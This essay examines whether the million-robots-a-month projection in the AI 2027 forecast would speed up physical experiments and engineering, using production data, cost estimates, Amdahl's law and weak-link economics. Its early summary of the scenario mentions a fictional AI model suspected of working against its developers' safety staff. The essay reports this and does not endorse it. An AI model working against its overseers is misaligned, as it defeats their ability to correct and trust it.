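# How much a million robots a month would speed up physical experiments and engineering

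## The claim and what it assumes

Engineers improve things like batteries and pumps by building samples, testing them and using the results to decide what to build next. Computer simulation replaces some of this work, but the rest requires physical labor, workshops and test equipment. Some forecasts of advanced AI hold that this physical work will speed up enormously once AI systems become better researchers than people. On this view, AI systems will direct factories that build huge numbers of robots, and the robots will run far more experiments than human laboratories can.

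*AI 2027*, a much-discussed forecast, describes factories making a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues.

### The passage in *AI 2027*

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI models take over more and more of its research. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going even though its safety staff suspect that one of its models was working against them. In November 2027 it starts using that model's successor, Agent-5, and runs 400,000 copies of it. A copy is one running instance of a model, and once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers can hold.

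In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-5 is superintelligent by mid-2028, meaning it far surpasses the best people in every field. In footnotes, they suppose that it thinks about 200 times as fast as a human. They also grant that it has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions, and that some people briefly remain better than it at some niche skills.

The robots come out of an arms race between the United States and China. To speed up military production, each country creates networks of special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where AI acts as the central planner and the government waives the usual red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers move in for high pay and do much of the early labour, with Agent-5 instructing them in every detail of construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. *The Industrial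 Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, treats such "AI-directed human labour" as an opening phase, followed by fully autonomous robot factories.

Companies also convert existing factories to make robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the pace at about five times that of factory conversions in the Second World War. Some of the new capacity goes to consumer goods and some to weapons, but most goes to building more capacity. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not give the share that goes to laboratories.

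The million a month is the output of this whole network of zones, apparently in both countries together, and no single plant comes near it. The figure also covers more than humanoids, at least in the other ending, where OpenBrain slows down and replaces the suspect model with safer ones. *AI 2027* still has robot production heading for a million a month there by the middle of 2028. In its footnotes, it counts all the new kinds of robot in this total, including general-purpose humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment, and adds that many of the "robots" cannot move about and would be better described as machine tools or as factory and laboratory equipment.

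The dates have changed since publication. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since published *AI 2040* (2026), a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. These changes don't affect the argument about experiments, because it counts time from the arrival of superintelligence, whenever that happens.

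### Where experiments come in

Laboratories appear in the scenario mainly as things to build. Robots help build newer and more efficient factories and laboratories, which produce more and better robots, which build more of both. Neither ending nor any footnote gives a figure for how much faster physical experiments would go.

The scenario's "AI R&D progress multiplier" measures how much AI speeds up AI research, not physical engineering. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier includes the time experiments take, but these are experiments on algorithms, which run on computers. It reaches 200 in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that a shortage of computing power for experiments would greatly slow research, so any multiplier above about 25 requires AI that chooses experiments, and learns from them, better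 than the best human researchers do. They give no such multiplier for engines or pumps. On robot design, they write only that superintelligent designers would still need real-world experimentation, though "substantially less of it" than human experts.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for a general audience, linked robots to experiments more plainly in an April 2025 interview that he and Kokotajlo gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. With a million robots a month, Alexander said, "you can actually do a lot of physical world experiments".

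Kokotajlo was more guarded. He contrasted *AI 2027* with older stories in which an AI emails its designs to a laboratory for hire and has working nanotechnology almost at once. In his scenario, the AI systems lack practical experience and have to gain it by having existing companies, factories and military suppliers build and test their designs. He guessed that this would take about a year, but said it might take several. He gave three reasons for thinking a year plausible, none of which was the number of robots. There would be something like a million AI copies, not far below his estimate of the existing scientific workforce. They would think 50 or 100 times as fast as people. They would also learn more from each experiment than the best human could, which he called the biggest factor.

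### What "faster" can mean

An example with invented numbers helps distinguish these claims. Suppose a manufacturer wants a water pump to move the same amount of water with a tenth less electricity. For each trial, an engineer chooses a shape for the impeller, the spinning part that drives the water. A workshop makes it, and a technician fits it to a test rig, runs the pump and works out the efficiency. Each trial takes two weeks. This is the cycle time, the time from deciding on one experiment to having a result that can guide the next. One rig therefore completes 26 trials a year. This is its throughput, the number of experiments completed per unit of time.

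Suppose further that the project needs 40 trials. With one rig, they take 80 weeks. With eight rigs, the manufacturer can test eight impellers in one round, which is a batch of experiments run at the same time, so none can use the others' results. But the engineers cannot settle the gap between impeller and casing until they know which impeller works best, and they cannot choose the right seal until they know the gap. Suppose that because of dependencies like these, the project needs at least five rounds. Its serial depth, the smallest number of rounds a problem needs because later trials depend on earlier results, is then five. Five rounds of eight trials take ten weeks.

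The speed-up is the old time to reach a stated engineering goal divided by the new time. Here it is 80 weeks divided by 10 weeks, or a factor of eight. What happens if the manufacturer keeps buying rigs?

| Test rigs | Trials a year | Weeks to reach the goal | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 80 | 1 |
| 8 | 208 | 10 | 8 |
| 80 | 2,080 | 10 | 8 |

Eighty rigs multiply throughput by eighty, but the pump still takes ten weeks because it needs five successive rounds of two weeks each. In general, a problem with serial depth *D* and cycle time *T* takes at least *D* × *T*, however much equipment is available. To finish sooner, the manufacturer has to shorten the cycle or find engineers who can reduce the number of rounds by predicting some results without a trial.

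Kokotajlo's reasons apply to different parts of the pump example. Faster thinking shortens the part of the cycle spent deciding what to test or working out what a result means. Better learning reduces the number of trials, and perhaps of rounds. Robots raise throughput, as extra rigs and technicians do, and may also shorten the handling work within each cycle.

### The argument in six premises

Neither Alexander nor Kokotajlo sets out the case for robots step by step. Put in order, it needs six premises.

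1. The robots get built. Factories reach something like a million a month and keep that rate up. Alexander himself is sceptical of the one-year build-up, as he admits in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), while Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, and Denain and Rivière, in *How fast could robot production scale up*, make estimates of their own.

2. There are enough AI copies to direct them. A single month's output would outnumber the 400,000 copies of Agent-5 by two and a half to one. In the slowdown ending, large AI models in data centres control the robots over the internet, and a robot that loses its connection falls back on a smaller model in its own body, good enough for most simple jobs. The premise is therefore partly about computing power.

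3. The robots can do experimental work. In the pump project this means fitting an impeller, spotting a leak and recognising when a sensor has come loose. Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose, again in the slowdown ending, that the new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement. Vehicles and assembly-line machines count towards the million as well, and they would be of little use at a test rig.

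4. Apparatus, materials and sites grow with them. A robot technician without a rig, a supply of metal and a floor with power and water tests nothing. The scenario covers some of this. The zones contain laboratories, part of the robot total is itself laboratory equipment, and the robot economy draws on human mines until it can open its own. Alexander expects automated biology laboratories and 3D printers to be among the first things that superintelligent systems would set out to develop.

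5. The experiments can run at the same time. This concerns experiments that serve one goal. It holds when few of them have to wait for the results of others, so that the serial depth is small.

6. Progress rises with the number of experiments. For the boldest version of the claim it has to rise in proportion: the ten-thousandth experiment must bring the goal as much closer as the tenth did.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

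Premises 1 to 4 support the weak conclusion that the world would run many more experiments each year. This conclusion does not depend on premise 5, because experiments on unrelated problems never have to wait for one another. If eighty rigs are too many for one pump, their owner can use them on eighty different pumps and still run eighty times as many experiments as with one rig.

The strong conclusion is that technology arrives proportionally sooner, so that a hundred times as many experiments means a hundredfold speed-up. Robots and laboratories are not enough for this. The pump project meets the first four premises in full, since its eighty rigs exist, work properly, and have staff and materials. But it fails premise 5 because its five rounds have to run one after another, so the speed-up stops at eightfold.

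If all forty trials are instead independent, forty rigs finish them in a single two-week round, a speed-up of forty. Eighty rigs also take two weeks. Testing a second forty impellers raises the year's count of experiments but doesn't finish the pump any sooner, so premise 5 holds and premise 6 fails. There are also cases between no benefit and a proportional one. If each extra experiment helps, but less than the one before, technology still comes sooner, but by a smaller factor than the rise in throughput.

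In the interview, Alexander moves from the weak conclusion towards the strong one. He expected the AI systems to be "getting a lot of physical world things done very quickly" because of the number of experiments possible, though he gave no ratio. Kokotajlo's case depends less on premise 6, because AI that learns more from each experiment needs fewer of them. Someone could reject the strong conclusion about robots and still accept Kokotajlo's estimate of about a year.

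Patel questioned the later premises in the same conversation. He asked his guests to imagine a million superintelligences in the 1960s with orders to cure cancer. If the cure depended on simulating a cell with modern chips, they would first have to create a chip industry and take it through forty years of improvements. Alexander answered that there may be several ways to cure cancer, and that the AI systems would look for the one with the fewest bottlenecks. He also cited SpaceX to show that a driven organisation can move several times faster than NASA, and imagined a separate AI copy working full time on each of the 10,000 parts in a rocket's supply chain. Patel replied that SpaceX had still needed two decades of experiments, which failed in ways that nobody would have expected. If each flight exposes a fault that no one foresaw, the next design has to wait for that flight, even if 10,000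 copies can work on the parts at once.

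## How much labour a million robots a month would supply

A million robots a month, the rate in *AI 2027*, is 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière of the research organisation Epoch AI estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The rate in *AI 2027* is about 750 times as high.

The size of this gap depends on what counts as a robot. Factories also made some 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. Counting these, the world already makes about four million robots a month, but hardly any of them could do a manual job such as changing an impeller. Robotic arms are more useful at a workbench, but factories made only about 570,000 that year, and that number has been doubling every eight years. The relevant count for experiments is the number of robots with arms and hands good enough for workshop and laboratory jobs. Humanoids are the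 best guide to that number because their output is growing fastest and their makers intend them for general manual work.

### Humanoid production in 2026

Humanoid production rose steeply in 2026, though counts differ. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, put the total at more than 22,000. A Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000 for China alone but did not disclose how it counted them, according to 廖 (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Even one company's total can depend on the definition used. Unitree, one of the largest makers, built 5,716 humanoids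 in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215.

Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. A million a month is 12 million a year, which is 200 times the 2026 figure and 24 times the 2030 figure.

Tesla's plans go much further. In early May 2026 the company stopped making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, and gave the space to Optimus, its humanoid robot. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Tesla was building several hundred a week by August, up from a few dozen in the spring. In October the first robots came off a new high-volume line designed for a million a year. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* gives a long-term target of ten million a year for a second plant, under construction in Texas. Together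 the new line and the Texas plant would nearly match the rate in *AI 2027*.

So far these are only intentions. Tesla has not published how many robots it has built at Fremont, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October that the line would need at least a year to reach 20,000 a week, and in December he put large-scale production around the last quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Tesla built its first robots there less than six months after its last cars, but it expects the increase to 20,000 a week to take at least twice as long.

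The two countries in the scenario's arms race also start from very different positions. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). In July the American government banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and their parts.

### What limits a faster build-up

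Denain and Rivière used two approaches to study how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that demand was almost unlimited and money was no obstacle.

Denain and Rivière first looked at how quickly factories had responded to sudden demand in the past. American output of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and by 2.8 a year after it. For tanks, the factor rose from 2.57 to 4.47. Synthetic rubber went from almost no growth to a factor of 4.65 a year, though the industry still took four years to build. In the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They then supposed that a similar shock would hit robot production at the end of 2027, when they expect roughly 200,000 humanoids a year to be made. Three years of growth at wartime rates would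 bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

They think that, with unlimited money, six to nine months is a realistic time to build a factory in China, where Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months. New plants elsewhere usually take two years or more, although American companies have converted existing car plants in six to ten months. They estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about as much floor space as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A large country could find that many workers, so the need for buildings and staff would do more to delay production than to limit its eventual scale.

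Parts are a tighter limit. For each part, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output by the number needed for one fairly simple humanoid. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. One humanoid needs about six of the planetary type. Suppliers make about three million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if humanoid makers bought them all. The last column of the table below shows how much the output of each part would have to rise to build 12 million humanoids a year.

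| Part | Humanoids a year from present world output | Increase needed for 12 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 12 times |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | about 10 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 8 times |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | about 2.6 times |

Denain and Rivière think reducer production could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock. Making reducers requires accuracy to a few micrometres but no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily in them. Allowing for these delays and shortages, they conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. A million a month is 12 million a year,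 which falls between the plausible range and the 15 million mark.

These estimates assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything, without direction from superintelligent AI. They also mostly leave out robots helping to build more robots, which drives the robot doubling times in other forecasts. They therefore indicate what people could do in three years, while *AI 2027* has superintelligent AI doing about as much in one.

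### Car factories under superintelligent management

Todd reached a much higher figure by starting from the car industry. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each comes to 135 billion kilograms. If converted car factories produced half that weight in 80-kilogram humanoids, they could make roughly a billion robots a year. Todd thought that this might take less than five years, but probably far longer if companies cannot convert car factories.

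By this estimate, 12 million robots would need only about 1.4% of the car industry's capacity. But weight is a poor measure of difficulty, because a humanoid has many more joints and motors per kilogram than a car. One reader of Todd's article objected that a car is close to a skateboard with seats, whereas people still hand-build machines with hundreds of fine movements, and expected the step from laboratory to factory to take 20 years. Factories already make thousands of humanoids, which is evidence against so long a delay, but Tesla's trouble with hands, described below, is the kind of problem the reader had in mind.

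Lithium is a smaller obstacle. Todd came across an estimate that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's present lithium production. By that estimate, batteries for 12 million robots a year would take about an eighth of present production.

Kokotajlo, replying to Todd, guessed that the world could reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. He noted that American aircraft production rose about tenfold in a year or two early in the Second World War. If people treated humanoids as the key to victory, they might multiply annual output by ten each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. Superintelligent managers might do it five times as fast, in about a year. Kokotajlo called these "wild guesses". Even a tenfold rise every year for five years would be faster than any of Denain and Rivière's wartime cases.

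Making a million robots a month would require much less. If production starts at 60,000 a year and grows by a factor of 4.65 a year, as synthetic rubber did, it reaches 12 million a year after about three and a half years. If superintelligent managers complete the same steps five times faster, it gets there in about eight months, nearly three years sooner. Premise 1's quantity of robots is therefore reasonable, but its date is much more speculative. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they are very uncertain about the fivefold figure, and no one has yet tested it in a factory.

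### From robots to hours of work

If factories reach a million robots a month and keep up that rate for a year, they will produce 12 million robots. The base case used from here on assumes that 5% of these, or 600,000, work on experiments.

Suppose also that each robot works 20 hours a day, with the other four for charging and upkeep. That makes about 600 hours a month. A full-time employee works about 150 hours a month, so if a robot gets as much done in an hour as a person, it does the work of four people. The 600,000 robots would then do the work of 2.4 million full-time staff.

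UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, estimated that the world had about 8.9 million full-time equivalent researchers in 2018. The robots would add labour equal to more than a quarter of that. But the count covers every field, including those without laboratories, and researchers spend much of their week reading, planning and writing. The count also excludes the technicians who do much of the manual work.

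A better comparison would be with manual research work alone. If researchers spent a third of their time on it, an illustrative figure, they would together supply the manual labour of about three million full-time workers, not counting technicians. Robots in the base case would not quite double this amount. Multiplying it by a hundred would take about 75 million robots working on experiments, more than six times the number built in the first year. Robots might still run more than twice as many experiments if better equipment reduced the labour each experiment needed, but the extra gain would then come from the equipment.

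The total depends heavily on the share of robots that go to experiments. The robots replace 480,000 workers if the share is 1%, and 9.6 million if it is 20%. The total also depends on how long robots last. If factories keep making a million a month, the number in service stops growing once a million wear out each month. It levels off at 36 million if robots last three years, as Todd assumes, but at six million, below the base case, if they last six months.

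Lasting three years would be hard for a robot that hardly ever stops. One critic of Todd's estimate pointed out that an average American car covers about 45,000 miles in three years, while a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million and go through several engines and transmissions. Todd had allowed a third of a robot's purchase price for maintenance each year, but the critic's comparison suggests more than twice the purchase price a year. For a $10,000 robot, that comes to about $2.50 an hour, still far below a technician's wage in a rich country. Breakdowns would reduce the amount of work done more than they would raise its cost, because a robot under repair does no work and takes up the time of whoever is fixing it.

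### What robots can do with their hands

Current robots fall well short of the base case. Tesla uses most of its Optimus robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those that work in its factories do specific, programmed tasks in supervised areas, according to Lambert. Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, drawing on The Information's reporting, adds that an Optimus can take days to learn basic tasks and may behave unpredictably in situations it has not trained for. Chinese robots do similar work. Teams of UBTECH's Walker S humanoids have sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines, and at a Beijing robot show in August 2026 companies demonstrated robots picking items off moving belts. Laboratory work needs many of the same movements but repeats them less often, and much of it involves equipment that somebody has just changed.

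The hand is the hardest part to make. The hand and forearm of the current Optimus contain more than 100 screws and other small components. Workers still do much of the assembly manually, and the machines don't always line the parts up correctly. Some of the touch sensors have failed in use, so Tesla is developing a sensor glove that technicians can replace without changing the whole hand. Musk expects his engineers to finish work on the robot's design, reliability and service life by the end of 2027.

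Better hands would also make production harder. Each Optimus hand has about 50 actuators, the small motors that move its joints. Denain and Rivière warn that if other makers follow, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. They doubt that this would slow the early build-up much, because simpler hands are good enough for warehouses and light manufacturing, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Their argument applies less well to laboratories, where robots would have to fit small seals or reconnect loose wires. Fixed arms or purpose-built machines could do some tasks, as they already do in automated laboratories, but the most awkward ones would still need good hands.

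Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about whether superintelligent AI would make today's robot bodies useful. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks that poor control software holds humanoids back more than poor bodies do. If she is right, much of the problem disappears in *AI 2027*, where the AI is already superintelligent when the robots arrive. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks the bodies are inadequate as well. He points to the human hand's many touch sensors and to the difficulty of gripping something firmly enough to lift it without crushing it. He also worries about robots that need repair after a few days. Once a prototype can do everything a person can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, durable copies.

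Remote-controlled robots help separate the two explanations, because a person supplies the intelligence. Students built one from about $30,000 of parts. With a person steering, it could make coffee, empty a dishwasher and fold laundry without sensitive fingers. This supports Cotra's explanation, at least for household tasks. Tesla's experience supports both explanations, since its robots have trouble with new situations and their touch sensors break. Better software could help a robot work around a weak hand, but it could not keep a worn motor from failing.

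Clumsy robots supply less labour because they work slowly and make mistakes. One mistake can ruin a whole experiment, and the risk grows with each step. If an experiment has 20 manual steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 82% of experiments without a mistake. At 95% per step, it completes only about 36%. The effects of slowness, mistakes and time under repair multiply together.

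| Change to the base case | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million |
| Three million robots in total instead of 12 million | 600,000 |
| Robots spend a quarter of their working hours under repair | 1.8 million |
| Robots work at half a person's speed | 1.2 million |
| A quarter of hours under repair, half speed and one experiment in five ruined | 720,000 |

Even in the last row, the workforce is as large as a big city's, and it would need no training beyond a software update. But robots that good do not yet exist, so premise 3 depends on improvements in hands and durability that may take longer than building the factories.

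### Enough AI copies, and what they would cost

After a year of production, the 12 million robots would outnumber the 400,000 copies of Agent-5 by 30 to one, but each copy thinks at about 200 times human speed, while a robot's arm moves at ordinary speed. If a copy could divide its attention perfectly among 30 robots, each robot would get nearly seven times as much thinking per hour as a human worker does. Giving the 600,000 robots in the base case human-speed attention would take less than 1% of the copies' combined thinking time.

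Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures for Agent-3, an earlier model in the scenario, provide another check. They estimate that 6% of OpenBrain's computing power could run about 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed. That is equivalent to six million copies at human speed, so 12 million would take about 12% of the company's computing power.

The largest models would probably not control every movement. They would be needed for other work, such as designing weapons and managing the economy, and signals to and from a distant data centre might take too long to stop a part from slipping. Smaller models inside the robots could do most of the steering and call on a larger one to plan a task or handle something unexpected. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that developers can make such smaller versions, such as Agent-3-mini, a compressed form of Agent-3 that costs less to run. Tesla plans to fit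 Optimus with a new chip around April 2027, which it says has about ten times the computing power of the previous one.

Todd roughly estimated how much computing a robot needs. He assumed that a person takes in or produces about 300 tokens of text a minute, where a token is a short chunk of text or other data that a model handles as one unit. He allowed ten times as many for video and checking the work, which comes to 180,000 tokens an hour. With OpenAI's o1, then the company's most expensive model, this would have cost about $10 an hour.

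Prices for leading models have since fallen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written. At those prices, an hour of robot work would cost between $0.90 and $4.50, depending on how many of the tokens were read rather than written. Most would probably be read, since a robot takes in far more video than it gives out in instructions. The cost could be higher if delicate work needs sharper video or quicker reactions than Todd allowed for, or much lower if a small model does the routine steering.

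The robot itself might cost less than this. Todd estimated that a $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour for hardware, a similar amount for maintenance and $0.03 for electricity. He put the price of today's humanoids at about $100,000, or roughly $4 an hour for hardware on the same assumptions, so the lower figure depends on mass production.

The base case uses about 4.3 billion robot-hours a year, so computing would cost roughly $4 billion to $19 billion a year at the Claude prices. Running all 12 million robots the same way would cost $78 billion to $390 billion a year, which gives their owners a strong reason to leave routine movements to a small model inside each robot.

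## Which parts of an experiment robots and AI copies can shorten

The 600,000 robots in the base case could run far more experiments than people do now, but each experiment would not necessarily finish sooner. An experiment's cycle time includes thinking, manual work and waiting. AI copies can speed up the thinking, and robots can speed up the manual work. Waiting for a test to finish or a scarce machine to become free is harder to reduce.

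### The steps of an experiment

In the pump project, the engineers' last step is to choose the seal that stops water leaking out along the shaft. Suppose they want to try a new rubber compound, and one trial takes 30 days. The table breaks down those 30 days, again with invented figures.

| Step | Days | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Design: choose the compound and the shape of the seal | 4 | Faster thinking |
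| Building: mould the seal and cut its housing | 8 | More hands and better workshop machines |
| Setting up: fit the seal, align the shaft, check the sensors | 4 | More hands, as long as there is room for them around the pump |
| Running: keep the pump going to see whether the seal leaks | 12 | Nothing, unless a different test can answer the same question |
| Measuring: record leakage and temperature | 0 | Nothing to shorten, since the sensors record during the run |
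| Interpreting: work out why the seal leaked or held | 2 | Faster thinking |

These figures exclude any wait for a free test rig. A second rig would remove that wait, but the seal would still need 12 days in the pump.

Robots can speed up manual work even if they move no faster than a technician, because they work longer hours. In the base case, a robot finishes the same job in about a quarter of the days. Extra robots help if the job can be divided, for example if one robot can cut the housing while another moulds the seal. A third robot would have little to do, and adding robots doesn't make the seal's rubber set faster.

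Measuring may take up most of an experiment if, for example, a metallurgist has to examine 500 samples under one microscope. Ten robots would finish that step in a tenth of the time if each had its own microscope, but they would hardly help if they had to share one.

### How far the cycle can shrink

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much a whole job gains when only part of it becomes faster:

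*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole job becomes. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before.

In the seal trial, thinking takes 6 of the 30 days, so *p* is 0.2. If AI copies think 100 times as fast as the engineers, *s* is 100 and *S* is 1 / (0.8 + 0.002), or about 1.25. The cycle falls from 30 days to just over 24. Infinitely fast thinking would save less than an hour and a half more.

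When parts of a trial speed up by different amounts, the fraction of the original time that remains is the sum of each part's share divided by its own speedup. If robots also do the building and setting up four times as fast, the trial takes 0.2/100 + 0.4/4 + 0.4, or 0.502, of its original time, which makes it about twice as fast.

| Change to the seal trial | Thinking (days) | Building and set-up (days) | Running (days) | Whole cycle (days) | Times faster |
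|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 12 | 30 | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.06 | 12 | 12 | 24.06 | 1.25 |
| Building and set-up 4 times faster | 6 | 3 | 12 | 21 | 1.43 |
| Both | 0.06 | 3 | 12 | 15.06 | 1.99 |
| Both take no time at all | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 2.5 |

The last row shows that the trial can't go more than 2.5 times as fast while the run takes 12 days, however good the AI and robots become. In the fourth row, where thinking and building have already sped up, the run makes up 80% of the cycle, so further improvements to the robots can save at most three days.

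The limit on the speedup is much higher for experiments that take far longer to prepare than to run. Testing an impeller's efficiency might take two weeks: three days of thinking, ten of making and fitting the part, and one of running the pump. The same improvements would reduce this to about three and a half days, making it four times as fast. Even if preparation took no time, the one-day run would limit the speedup to 14 times.

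Throughput has no such limit. A laboratory that runs one seal trial at a time completes about 12 a year, or 24 once the cycle is cut from 30 days to 15. If it has enough equipment and robots to run 1,000 trials at once, it completes about 24,000 a year, 2,000 times the original number. But each result still takes 15 days, so if choosing the seal needs five successive rounds, the engineers finish in 75 days instead of 150, which is only twice as fast.

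In *AI 2027*, a century passes within the collective of Agent-5 copies in six months. At that speed, a 12-day run would feel to them like six and a half years. They could use that time to plan for every likely result, so that work on the next seal could begin within minutes of the run ending. They might also find a reason in old test records to skip a trial, which would save far more time than planning because it would save a whole run.

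### When there is too little apparatus

A laboratory needs 1,000 pumps on 1,000 rigs to run 1,000 trials at once. The argument for robots therefore assumes, in premise 4, that the supply of apparatus, materials and sites grows along with the number of robots. This is a fairly safe assumption for pumps. A rig is mostly pipes, motors and sensors, which factories already make in large numbers, and robots good enough to run the trials could probably assemble the rigs too.

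Many engineers rely on equipment that is much harder to copy. Aircraft designers need time in wind tunnels, and companies developing nuclear fuel need space in test reactors, which expose samples to intense radiation. Materials scientists use beamlines, the stations at a particle accelerator where a beam strikes a sample. Rocket engineers need launch sites, and anyone developing a new kind of transistor needs a chip factory. Robots can't replace any of these facilities, but they can help build more of them.

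Until then, extra robots mostly prepare more samples for the same machines. Suppose a test reactor can take 30 fuel samples a year and people prepare 30. If robots prepare 300, the reactor still tests 30. If the laboratory tests samples in order of arrival, 270 are waiting after a year and the next to arrive waits nine years, so the extra labour has made the cycle longer. A sensible laboratory would test only the 30 most promising samples, so the benefit would depend on how well AI copies could pick them.

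Robots could also get more use out of existing equipment. If robot crews worked 20 hours a day, every day, a wind tunnel that now runs 40 hours a week could run 140 and complete three and a half times as many tests. Large accelerators often run day and night already, so they have less room for improvement.

In *AI 2027*, a shortage of computing power holds back AI research in much the same way. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, the model that designs Agent-5, at about 50 times human thinking speed. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, yet algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as before. Physical engineering would face a similar shortage of equipment, which often takes longer to build than a rack of chips.

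### Complements and weak links

Economists call two inputs complements when each is of little use without the other, like fuel samples and reactor space. Inputs are substitutes when one can do the other's job, as a robot technician could do a human technician's. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily users can replace one input with another. It is roughly the percentage by which users reduce their use of one input relative to the other when that input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other.

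At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so a second fuel sample is useless without a second space in the reactor. Below one, adding more of the plentiful input brings output closer to a ceiling set by the scarce one. At one or above, there is no ceiling. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a research review by Trammell and Korinek (2023), puts the elasticity between labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) at no more than one today.

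Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the many separate tasks that go into producing something. In its simplest form, their formula is:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y* is total output, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of each task done, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …, which works like adding up the days in a cycle. If every task but one becomes infinitely productive, total output equals the output of the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti call such a task a weak link.

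They use an elasticity of 0.3, partly because studies of labour and capital nearly always find values below one. They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, companies should have shifted towards it enough to raise that share.

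On this basis, Jones and Tonetti calculate that output would rise by only 18% if a third of the economy's work, roughly the part people do by thinking, became infinitely productive. The result depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5 output would rise by 50%, and at 0.75 it would more than triple.

### What the weak-link model implies for research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the idea to research budgets. About two-thirds of research spending goes on labour, and the rest on equipment, materials and buildings. He assumes bottlenecks as strong as those in Amdahl's law. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, research would progress 2.25 times as fast for the same money. If AI improved only half of those tasks and left the others to ordinary equipment such as accelerators and microscopes, research would progress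 1.44 times as fast.

Amdahl's law alone would give 1.5 for the larger improvement, because a third of the work disappears. Benjamin Jones gets a higher figure because his laboratory also moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks, so each gets 50% more. Saved time can't be moved to other tasks in this way. If engineers save six days of thinking, a seal's 12-day run still takes 12 days.

The gain becomes much larger once machines also take over work that people now do. If machines were infinitely capable at every task they perform, taking over a quarter of human research tasks would make progress four times as fast, and taking over 90% would make it 225 times as fast. Even with infinite capability, they would have to take over at least about half of the tasks to make progress ten times as fast. If they took over 80%, they could reach that tenfold acceleration by being only about ten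 times as productive as now.

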